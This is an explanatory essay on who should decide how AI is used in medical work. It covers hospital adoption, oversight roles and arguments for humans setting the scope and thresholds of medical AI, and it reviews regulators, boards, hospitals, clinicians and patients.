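# Human supervision of AI in biomedicine: who should decide how AI is applied in medical work

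## What AI does in medical work and where people decide about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does work that used to need a trained person, such as finding a bleed on a brain scan, estimating which patient on a ward is likely to get worse, or writing up a visit. Most of it is either predictive or generative. Predictive AI learns patterns from past records or images and gives a score or category for a new case. Generative AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produces new text. Supervision, which laws often call "human oversight", covers all the arrangements people use to check, limit, correct and stop these systems.

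US hospitals have adopted both predictive and generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey conducted between April and October 2025. They estimate that 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with any AI used it, on average, for about nine of the sixteen purposes the survey listed.

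Those figures come from a form meant for whoever knew most about each hospital's IT, and a "yes" means only that the hospital uses the tool somewhere, perhaps on a single ward. The answers are also more than a year old, and one figure doubled in a year, so current use is probably higher.

### The systems

More medical AI products are made for reading images than for any other task. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports 1,039 radiology tools on the list in December 2025, nearly 80% of the total. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A listed product may have few buyers. In the hospital survey, 55% of respondents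 used AI to help interpret medical images. A typical tool examines a CT scan of the head (a three-dimensional X-ray), marks the regions that look like fresh bleeding and attaches a probability.

Risk-scoring software uses the patient's record instead of an image. It calculates the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from blood results, pulse, age and diagnoses. When the score passes a set level, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

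Note-writing has since overtaken both. In "ambient documentation", a microphone picks up the conversation between doctor and patient, and software turns the recording into a structured note for the doctor to correct and sign. It was the most common of the sixteen uses, at 73%. Doctors still have to check the notes, which can read fluently but omit important information. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which such tools cut documentation time, but clinicians still edited the notes and worried about their accuracy.

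Clinicians also ask language models questions directly. The best-documented case is OpenEvidence, a platform for clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that it grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, all of them US physicians, physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and far more were about treatment than diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of a doctor's questions fell outside the doctor's own field, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary for Swiss doctors. Doctors are least able to notice wrong answers to such questions. The study did not measure accuracy or what happened to patients, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

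Nearly 40% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI to summarize research and standards of care. Suppliers are also building such tools into the patient record. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to start using a tool that pulls points from the record for an office visit. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, makes the tool. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) described an integration between Epic's records and ChatGPT for Healthcare that followed within weeks.

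*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that plan, coordinate and carry out work in many steps across different programs. An ordinary model might suggest a follow-up blood test, while an agent might also draft the order, book the appointment and message the patient.

Suppliers are moving quickly toward agents that carry out tasks. Since October 2026, Epic's agents have been able to perform tasks inside other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*), and Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The note-writing company Heidi says its relaunched product carries out the tasks that arise from a visit (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous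 Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*). Utah has even tried having AI renew prescriptions. The hospital survey had no category for agents and so gives no figure for their adoption, but Mache and colleagues write that people still start or supervise most AI in healthcare.

Laboratories and drug companies use AI too. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks, which helps chemists look for molecules that will bind to it. Other tools sort through trial data or draft the analysis. These outputs reach patients indirectly and slowly, through trials and regulators, and the people in a position to catch a mistake are mostly scientists and statisticians.

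### One scan, from purchase to patient

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the head-scan tool as a worked example of supervision. Someone has to make a choice about the tool at six or more points as it moves through a hospital.

People first decide about AI when a hospital buys it. Among hospitals that use AI on images, 73% get it only from sources other than their patient record supplier, so someone usually has to make a separate decision about it. Separate decisions are less common for AI that writes messages to patients, since 77% of the hospitals that use it rely solely on their record supplier. Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals with Epic records were about 20 percentage points more likely to use predictive or generative AI than hospitals with other suppliers, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. A hospital's choice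 of record system may therefore largely determine which AI it uses years later.

Next, the hospital has to specify which scans the tool may examine, such as only those of adults or emergency patients, and what it may do with the result. The tool could only mark suspicious regions, move a scan to the top of the radiologists' list, or clear a scan as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The regulator authorises a product for an intended use, and the hospital can allow less. The system's scope of use is the tasks, patients or data, settings and actions that the hospital permits, together with the exclusions.

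Then somebody sets the alarm threshold, the probability above which the tool flags a scan. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the scan and 50 of them are bleeding. At a low threshold, the tool flags 48 of the 50, along with 190 scans that show no bleed. At a high threshold, it flags 42 of the 50 and only 38 scans that show no bleed. The low threshold finds six more bleeds but raises 152 more false alarms, about 25 for each extra bleed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed bleed does to a patient and on what work radiologists must set aside to look at a false alarm. The software does not determine the answer, so a hospital that keeps the manufacturer's default threshold is accepting the manufacturer's judgment.

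No actual patient is involved until this point. When the tool gives a probability above the threshold, the scan moves up the list, and a radiologist looks at the images and decides whether there is a bleed. The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage might leave very little human involvement at this stage. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

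A radiologist who disagrees with the tool must be able to override it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Atiku and colleagues summarise it, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and can disregard, override or interrupt it where appropriate. A note-writing tool does not count as high-risk merely because it generates clinical text. Overriding also requires the ability to read the scan without help, which professionals can lose by relying on a machine, a process called deskilling. After the radiologist's decision, the output affects the patient's care, for example through an operation, a drug or a night under observation.

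The last choice is whether to withdraw a tool. In the example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in a system's performance over time because patients, equipment, data or software have changed. Even a new scanner can cause it. If the tool has got worse, somebody must decide whether to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The radiologist on shift can reject individual flags, but this does not take the tool out of service.

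### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for these choices come from the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, in which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described three arrangements.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist has to confirm a bleed before the report goes out. The expert group said that intervening in every decision is often impossible and often undesirable, and it did not treat this approach as the ideal for every system.

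With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Suppose the tool reorders the radiologists' list without asking anyone, and a coordinator keeps an eye on the list and can move a scan back. The coordinator is on the loop. (The group's own definition also took in human intervention while engineers are still designing the system, a part that has mostly dropped out of everyday use.)

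Under a human-in-command approach, people decide whether to use an AI system, where to use it and within what limits. For example, a hospital committee might allow a system for adults in the emergency department, bar it for children and suspend it after a bad audit.

In *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, written for the education nonprofit BioLiterate, Chen argues that the three arrangements are separate functions that work together at different levels, rather than steps from more human involvement to less. The head-scan tool supports this view, since one hospital could use all three arrangements for it on the same day. Chen would put a person in the loop for diagnosis, treatment and triage of individual patients, and on the loop for large-scale work such as monitoring the health of a whole population. Hospitals can also set an autonomy level for each task, which is how far a system may go before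 a person has to authorise the individual case.

### Setting the scope of use and checking one output

People use "human control" to mean both being in command, which is deciding what a system may do, and being in the loop, which is checking one thing it has done. The two are easy to confuse, but they require different information and correct different faults.

If the tool tends to miss small bleeds in patients over eighty, a radiologist who looks only at flagged scans will never see the bleeds it misses. A radiologist who reads every scan may catch one, and a colleague may catch another, but neither has much reason to suspect a pattern. Someone who compares a year of results by age will see the pattern quickly and can add a sentence to the rules that excludes patients over eighty from the tool's use. But that person does not know whether the patient now in the scanner is bleeding.

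Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses results in bulk to change the system or how staff use it. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts. Chen makes the related point that significant harm in healthcare can come from a flawed decision to deploy, for instance after inadequate testing across different populations, rather than from wrong outputs. Adding more reviewers would do little to address that kind of harm.

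Whether people should check an AI tool's outputs is a separate question from who should decide how the tool is used. Suppose someone shows that a tool reads head scans better than the radiologists who check it, and that their corrections do more harm than good. That would be a strong reason to drop the check, but it would not settle who decides which patients the tool is for, how many false alarms to accept to catch one more bleed, and when to switch the tool off. Likewise, a good case for having people make those decisions would not prove that a person should sign off on every output.

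With general-purpose chatbots, the clinician makes both decisions at once. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of practising nurses, contrasts the AI that hospitals select and manage inside their own systems with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which any clinician can open on their own initiative. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a dose has picked the tool, decided what it is for and judged the answer in about a minute, without a committee. This is now ordinary behaviour. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of US physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they use AI daily. According to Doximity, few of them have clear rules for it.

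## The argument that people must set the limits

The argument for keeping people in command of medical AI has four premises:

1. Choosing what an AI system is for involves value judgements that accuracy figures cannot settle.
2. Patients have a claim to a justification from someone who can answer for that choice.
3. An AI system cannot at present bear that responsibility.
4. A badly chosen use repeats its error across many patients, so someone outside the system must be able to revise it.

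If these are true, people should decide what a system may do, for which patients and within what limits.

International bodies have endorsed most of this argument. The World Health Organization (WHO) based its 2021 guidance on six principles. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), an edition of that guidance from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists protecting human autonomy first and also includes responsibility and accountability. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, came closest to endorsing the whole argument in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The recommendation accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, but reserves for people the decision to hand over control. It also calls on governments to ensure that a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company,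 can always be held responsible. The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), adopted by the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, gives physicians final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment and calls for continued monitoring of AI after hospitals install it.

Declarations like these mostly announce positions. Most of the reasoning comes from philosophers, lawyers and clinicians.

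### What accuracy figures leave open

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses an ordinary laboratory task, counting plasma cells in bone marrow. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. Developers who train a model on such cells may settle each disagreement by majority vote, so the model learns the majority's labels. A model with 94% accuracy agrees with those labels 94% of the time, which is different from being right about the patient.

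The choice of measure matters too. Plasma cells may be only 1% to 15% of the cells in a sample. If they are 5%, a model that never reports a plasma cell is 95% accurate but useless for detecting them.

Better measurement would correct some of these faults, but Gitau's remedy is to choose the measure according to the clinical purpose. A screening test should miss as few cases as possible, while a test that confirms an existing suspicion may balance errors differently. Someone has to decide which purpose the tool serves, because the test data can't determine it.

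The problem is sharper in treatment. In a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic work, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that knowing the facts about a patient is not enough to know what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, or what a finding means in a particular clinic on a particular day.

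The premise has limits. If one head-scan tool finds more bleeds than another in every group of patients, raises fewer false alarms and costs the same, a hospital can choose it on accuracy without thinking hard about values. But its better accuracy does not settle whether to let it clear scans without a radiologist.

### What patients can ask for

People who make a value judgement on someone else's behalf normally owe that person reasons. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) base this duty on informed consent. They argue that patients have a right to an explanation of the treatment they agree to, so a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis must be able to explain how the system reached it. They conclude that "black boxes", systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot follow, should not replace a doctor's judgement.

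But doctors already prescribe treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Verdicchio and Perin reply that in ordinary care the doctor can tell the patient what medicine knows and what it doesn't, whereas a black box replaces the doctor's own reasoning with unexplained steps that may contain hidden value judgements. This reply is only partly convincing, because a doctor can tell a patient that a drug with an unknown mechanism reduced deaths in a trial, and could say the same of a well-tested AI tool.

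The argument for setting limits requires less than Verdicchio and Perin ask for. A patient whose bleed the tool missed can ask why the hospital used it on people like her, how many misses the hospital was prepared to accept, and what it will do now. A committee can answer these questions even if the tool is a black box, provided it tested the tool and recorded its reasons. The World Medical Association allows for this under what it calls "consent for governance", in which patients may place justified trust in physicians, institutions and regulators where full technical understanding is impractical. That trust is justified only if someone in those institutions knows the reasons for the decisions.

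### Why the system cannot answer for itself

Verdicchio and Perin hold that a responsible agent must be able to deliberate and respond to rules, which they call autonomy, and must be aware of its decisions as its own, which they call sentience. In their view, an AI system might have a good deal of autonomy but has no sentience.

Others disagree. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have defended a "mind-less morality", in which artificial agents can count as moral agents without any inner life. On a view that Verdicchio and Perin attribute to the legal scholar Mulligan, a robot that does what it intended, without being forced from outside, is as blameworthy as a human who does the same. Verdicchio and Perin reply that penalties discourage bad conduct because the offender and everyone else can see the act as the offender's own. Nobody would see a missed cancer as the AI system's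 own act, so punishing the system would communicate nothing. It might also let the people who built and used the system escape blame.

The appeal to sentience is the weak part of this argument. It is hard to say whether a machine could be sentient, and responsibility may not depend on sentience. Courts make companies pay damages, for example, even though companies are not sentient.

Parsons and Rodman give a stronger reason. They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows", and they contrast a clinician who will have to answer for the result with "a system with nothing to lose", as UVA Research News quotes them. A doctor can lose a licence and a company can lose money and customers, but an AI system has no licence or money of its own. It can generate a fluent justification on request, but nothing happens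 to it if the justification is bad.

A legislature could change part of this by, for example, requiring every autonomous system to have its own insurance fund to compensate injured patients. People would still have provided the money and decided to deploy the system, so a patient who wanted reasons would still have to ask them. The law has barely begun to change. In August 2026 epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, pointed out that regulation and liability assume a supervising human and that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. The premise says "at present" because these institutional arrangements could change.

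### Why someone outside must be able to change the use

A doctor who tends to underrate chest pain in young women might see two such patients a week, while colleagues with different habits see the others. Suppose a triage tool, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, has the same tendency. If forty emergency departments use the tool and each sees ten such patients a week, it affects 400 patients a week, and a second department that uses it will repeat the first one's mistake.

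Verdicchio and Perin think the law should treat a harmful AI system roughly as it treats a dangerous offender who is not responsible for his actions. To prevent harm, authorities could suspend, reprogram or ban the system because of the risk it poses, without having to find it guilty.

Software can monitor itself faster than any committee can, but it checks its results against whatever target the developers supplied. Gitau warns that a good average can hide failures on a plasma cell variant most common in aggressive disease, and a program could check for those failures every night. But if the developers trained the triage tool to predict which patients hospital staff admitted, and staff had been wrongly sending young women home, the nightly check will show excellent agreement with the records even when the tool repeats that error.

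This premise alone doesn't show that people must set the limits, because the outsider it requires could be a second AI system with a different target. A person is needed only because someone has to be accountable for deciding whether to change the tool or leave it running.

### When human control costs lives

The sharpest criticism of human control came in August 2026, when Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA*. They argue that in the "cognitive" parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and the management of chronic disease, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors do, even when the doctors use AI. They also argue that where AI is consistently better than people, a person who corrects it is likely to make the care worse. If so, requiring people to correct it would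 lead to avoidable deaths.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence, including a 2023 trial of people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days. The four concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs the AI care company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

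The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Many people might, if it were more likely to save them than a doctor. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) includes a better reply from Jolene Ackerson, a consultant who has worked as a physician assistant in intensive care. She writes that someone has to answer for the outcome when an algorithm is confident and wrong. She is right, but a person can answer for an outcome without having checked the algorithm's output beforehand.

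Traditional medical ethics gives doctors little defense against limits on their discretion. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, argues that doctors have professional discretion only because it serves patients. If something else serves patients better, hospitals may restrict that discretion, and may even be obliged to. The essay concludes that doctors still needed their discretion because of the limits of AI tools at the time, but those tools have since improved a great deal.

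All of this counts much more against making people check outputs than against having people set the limits. A hospital that finds Emanuel and colleagues persuasive can write a scope of use that lets an AI adjust insulin with no doctor involved, but people would still be deciding what the AI may do. Even the insulin trial relied on a human decision, because somebody chose the target that defines an "optimal" dose.

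Still, people in charge can cause deaths. A committee can delay a good tool for a year, or reject it to protect a department's income. If a doctor must approve every result, patients in a district without doctors get none. People who keep a better system from patients therefore owe them reasons, just as much as people who let a bad one in.

### A system that picks its own cases

Perhaps AI could also be better than people at setting the limits. Some models already do a little of this. Gitau describes "selective prediction", in which a model passes a case to an expert instead of answering when its confidence falls below a set level. If a model rates a cell as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else, abstaining is safer than picking the likelier label. A system might go further by learning from outcomes which patients it handles better than doctors do and adjusting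 its own limits every week, which a committee that meets four times a year could hardly match.

To learn this, though, the system needs a measure of how well a patient was handled, and the best choice for survival may not be the best for pain or cost. A defender of the system might reply that it could infer the hospital's priorities from the committee's past decisions. If it does this well, the claim that data can't supply value judgements is much weaker.

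The claims about justification and responsibility still hold. A clerk who can predict all of a judge's rulings has still not decided a case, and a losing party cannot appeal against the clerk's forecast. Likewise, correctly predicting what the committee would have said does not commit anyone to defending it. The committee has to adopt the boundary. It can do that in advance by letting the system redraw the boundary within a stated range, which is what UNESCO means by people deciding to cede control.

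The main danger is that people start approving proposed boundaries out of habit. Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians truly own a decision only when they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A committee that approved forty boundaries in a row without reading them would fail that test and would have little actual control.

### When the vendor has already decided

A more cynical objection is that "humans decide" means in practice that the vendor's staff decide. KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), an opinion piece on a site for clinicians' writing, warns that doctors who do not design medical AI will practise inside systems that others designed. It compares this to how hospital mergers, insurers and private equity have already shifted power away from doctors.

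Verdicchio and Perin show how many decisions people make before a doctor sees a result. One of their examples is software that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Its output depends on the maker of the scanner, the company that supplied the image-processing software, the people who compiled a reference "average brain", the researchers who decided which measurements count, and the programmers. With deep learning, the method behind most recent image-reading tools, other people choose the training data and the structure of the network. Training stops when the error rate falls below a level that the designers consider acceptable, which is a value judgement that few patients or doctors will ever hear about.

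This is probably true of the many hospitals that get AI from the supplier of their record system. But it doesn't refute the argument, which is about who should decide. It shows that many of these choices are unclaimed decisions, meaning consequential choices about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priority that nobody takes responsibility for justifying. The vendor says the hospital was free to change the setting, and the hospital says it used the product as supplied.

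The four premises do not rule out vendors. A company can give reasons, pay damages and withdraw a product, so it could be held accountable for many decisions. But it is poorly placed to justify a choice that depends on one hospital's patients and staffing. The American College of Physicians made a related argument in a September 2026 position paper. According to epocrates' summary, the college considers local governance essential because the FDA's review of AI devices is still quite limited. The four premises do not establish which local people should have the authority.

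### A triage system requests its own threshold

A hypothetical triage system estimates, more accurately than any doctor, each arriving patient's chance of needing life-saving treatment within the hour. A hospital committee has ruled that anyone above 5% sees a doctor immediately. The system, which runs as an agent, sends the committee a request to set that threshold itself, hour by hour, and attaches a correct forecast of deaths and waiting times under the new arrangement.

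A lower threshold means that more people see a doctor immediately and everyone else waits longer. One of those waiting is a man with a kidney stone, who is in agony but in no danger. The system can forecast how many hours of severe pain the change will cause and how many deaths it will prevent, but it cannot work out from those forecasts how much pain is worth accepting to prevent one death. If the committee decides that, the system will calculate the best threshold for each hour better than the committee would. The committee still needs to make the value judgement of how to weigh pain against the risk of death, but it has no special reason to choose the number 5.

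After six hours, the man with the kidney stone wants to know why he is still waiting. Telling him that the system raised the threshold for pain and lowered it for danger explains the wait but doesn't justify it. To justify it, the hospital would have to tell him that it puts a small risk of someone's death ahead of hours of someone else's pain, and name a person who will defend that choice. His claim to a justification doesn't depend on the system's accuracy. A very accurate system also has no more to lose than a poor one, so accuracy doesn't make it any more able to answer him.

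Accuracy does affect who should make revisions, and it supports a role for both the system and people. The system will detect a crowded waiting room long before the next committee meeting, so routine adjustments are better left to it. But if its urgency ratings are based on records in which staff underestimated the urgency of patients' conditions when they spoke little English, it will build that mistake into a new threshold every hour. The forecast will still look fine because it uses the same records. Someone outside the system must be able to compare the results with other evidence and freeze the threshold.

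So the committee can say yes. It might allow the system to move the threshold between 3% and 8%, state how it weighs pain against danger, require a log of every change, and name a person who can return the threshold to 5%. No one would review the system's score before it affected a patient's care. The committee could also say no, but it would need a reason. If the forecast shows fewer deaths without longer waits, the committee could not tell the family of a patient who died that it refused because it preferred to make the decision itself.

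### Approving every output

As the triage case suggests, a hospital can satisfy all four premises without having a person approve every output.

Many medical bodies want more than that. Under the World Medical Association's "physician-in-the-loop" principle, a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect care. Yet the preamble to the same statement allows AI to perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. The two seem to conflict, since a task is not independent if a physician has to review every result. The four premises support the preamble. UNESCO also goes beyond the premises when it says that humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

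The argument that people must set the limits on AI needs another premise to show that people must also approve its outputs. That premise could be empirical, that reviewers catch more errors than they introduce, or moral, that patients have a right to a human decision about their own bodies even if it is worse on average. Parsons and Rodman come close to the moral premise, because the accountable person in their account is a clinician who thinks about the individual patient. The moral premise is plausible for deciding whether to risk a major operation, but much less so for ordering the scans on a radiologist's list.

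Verdicchio and Perin reject full automation, but they do not want doctors to check everything. They borrow a "principle of confidence" from the law on shared activities such as driving and surgery, where each person may rely on the others to do their part until there is a clear sign that someone isn't. A doctor could rely on a certified tool in the same way. The principle would not protect a doctor who used the tool outside its authorised purpose or trusted it despite concrete and serious doubts.

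They then make an exception for opaque machine-learning systems, where they consider such confidence unwise and suggest that the doctor reach a diagnosis independently of the AI. So much current medical AI is opaque machine learning that the rule would apply to few systems. They also assume that an independent diagnosis would make the patient safer, but whether it does depends on how well doctors and AI perform together.

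## Which people decide, and who answers for harm

Legislators, device regulators, licensing boards, hospital managers, clinicians and patients all decide something about medical AI, yet all of them can overlook an important choice. For example, a hospital could have an authorised head-scan tool, a signed contract and a licensed radiologist on every shift, but nobody who chose the tool's alarm threshold or could justify it to a patient.

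### Legislatures

Legislators can ban a use of AI, reserve a task for licensed people, or impose duties on the companies that make AI systems and the hospitals that use them. Because they answer to voters, they have a better claim than any hospital committee to settle questions of value for a whole country. But they write rules for thousands of products at once, under pressure from industry and patients, and are unlikely to know how a particular radiology department is staffed at night.

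The EU's AI Act separates the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses it. In *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain that the provider of a high-risk system must document the system, manage its quality and show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, hospitals must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. Either party can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

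None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Emergency patient triage is on the high-risk list, and the head-scan tool is a medical device. Guides from before July, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give August 2026 as the deadline. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the new duties.

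Some of the Act already applies. Under *Article 113*, its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025. They cover, for example, software that uses hidden cues to manipulate patients into taking a drug. Hospitals also had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but since the July regulation they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Most AI medical devices may never come directly under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, describes a European Commission proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act where those rules would not apply directly. Hospitals' duties are in the same chapter as the requirements for manufacturers, so they would probably not apply directly either. Medical device law would still apply, but it mainly regulates manufacturers.

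Some US states have reserved certain decisions for licensed professionals. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to process requests for care, but only a physician or another qualified licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, while letting licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Laws like these specify what kind of person must decide, but do much less to ensure that the person has the time or information to disagree with the software.

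### Device regulators

In the United States, the FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell a device for. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as flagging suspected bleeds on adults' head scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first, and submits evidence to support it. FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough. If the manufacturer later wants to sell the device for clearing scans without a radiologist, it generally needs a new authorisation.

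FDA reviewers can see test data that no hospital sees, but the public evidence is thin. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a review in which 1,012 FDA device summaries scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. A separate study of 903 AI devices found that clinical performance studies were reported for 505. Only 41 of those studies followed patients forward in time, and only 12 randomised them. Manufacturers may have done more testing and reported it only to the agency, but hospital committees have little published evidence to go on.

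The FDA has little power over how a device is used once it reaches a hospital. Federal law bars the agency from interfering when a clinician uses a legally marketed device on a patient for a purpose other than the one it was marketed for. Congress has also exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided that they can check the basis of its advice. And because a product's status as a medical device depends on its intended use, which is judged largely by the maker's claims, a chatbot sold as a general assistant can answer medical questions without counting as one.

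The FDA has its own pressures, since critics blame it both for harmful devices and for slow approvals, and manufacturers' fees pay for part of its device reviews. Even if the FDA were perfectly careful, it would not decide how many false alarms a hospital with two radiologists on duty at night should accept.

### Licensing boards

State medical boards license and discipline doctors. Most of their members are doctors, so they know what careful practice looks like, but they usually learn of a problem from a complaint after a patient has been hurt. A board can discipline a doctor who lets software prescribe without adequate checks. It has no comparable power over the software, which has no licence, or over the threshold a hospital sets for it.

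Medical boards and legislators now have to consider whether software could hold a licence. The American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* rejects the idea. A resolution submitted to the association in March 2026 went further, calling for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In Utah, state officials and the medical board have already clashed over AI that renews prescriptions.

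Doctors have a financial interest in how AI is used in medical work. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dentist-controlled dental board, which had tried to drive non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The court held that a board run by active members of a profession is not automatically exempt from competition law. When a medical board keeps AI out of a task, it may be protecting patients, doctors' incomes or both, and its members are poorly placed to judge which.

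*AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports on the association's October framework for AI agents, which requires evidence before a system gains clinical authority. So despite its stance on licences, the association seems to accept that software could gain some authority without becoming a doctor. An agent might, for example, adjust doses within limits for which a licensed person remains responsible.

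### Hospital managers and their committees

Managers have the most practical power over a particular tool. They choose the product, which patients it is used for and how it is staffed. They can usually set its threshold if the vendor allows it, and they can switch the tool off. The American Medical Association's governance toolkit, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, advises them to decide which uses to permit and prohibit, assign accountability and train staff.

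They are also best able to find out how a tool performs on their own patients, though many will not know unless someone measures it. Their interests are mixed. A manager who raises the threshold saves radiologists' time this week, but the bleeds the tool then misses are spread over a year and several doctors, and nobody may ever connect them with the change.

Managers can't change every setting, because the vendor may control updates, what the model optimises and sometimes the threshold. Liu and Liu want hospitals to record which settings they can change and which the vendor has fixed.

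### Clinicians

A clinician knows things about the patient that are missing from the record, and can often reject an output on the spot. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024), an article on the ethics of decision-support software, argues that clinicians vouch for the tools they use, including the trade-offs built into them. That asks a lot of a radiologist who did not choose the tool and was never told its threshold. More practically, the article suggests that hospitals should give clinicians a way to feed their judgements back into how the tool works.

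Clinicians may not be free to refuse a tool either. Liu and Liu point out that once a validated tool becomes routine, colleagues and employers may expect clinicians to use it, so a doctor has to justify not using it as much as relying on it. Clinicians also have to consider their own workload, income and risk of being sued.

In June 2026, American Medical Association delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist with care and insurance decisions but not make them autonomously. The policies would give physicians authority over individual cases, but not over the hospital's choice of threshold.

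### Patients and the public

An adult who is able to decide can refuse an operation, but refusing the AI that helped recommend it is harder because the hospital may have no other way of doing the work. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, proposes that patients should have the right to know what AI is doing in their care, to choose or contest its involvement where feasible, and to reach a human who can change or reverse the decision. These ethical proposals go well beyond most current law.

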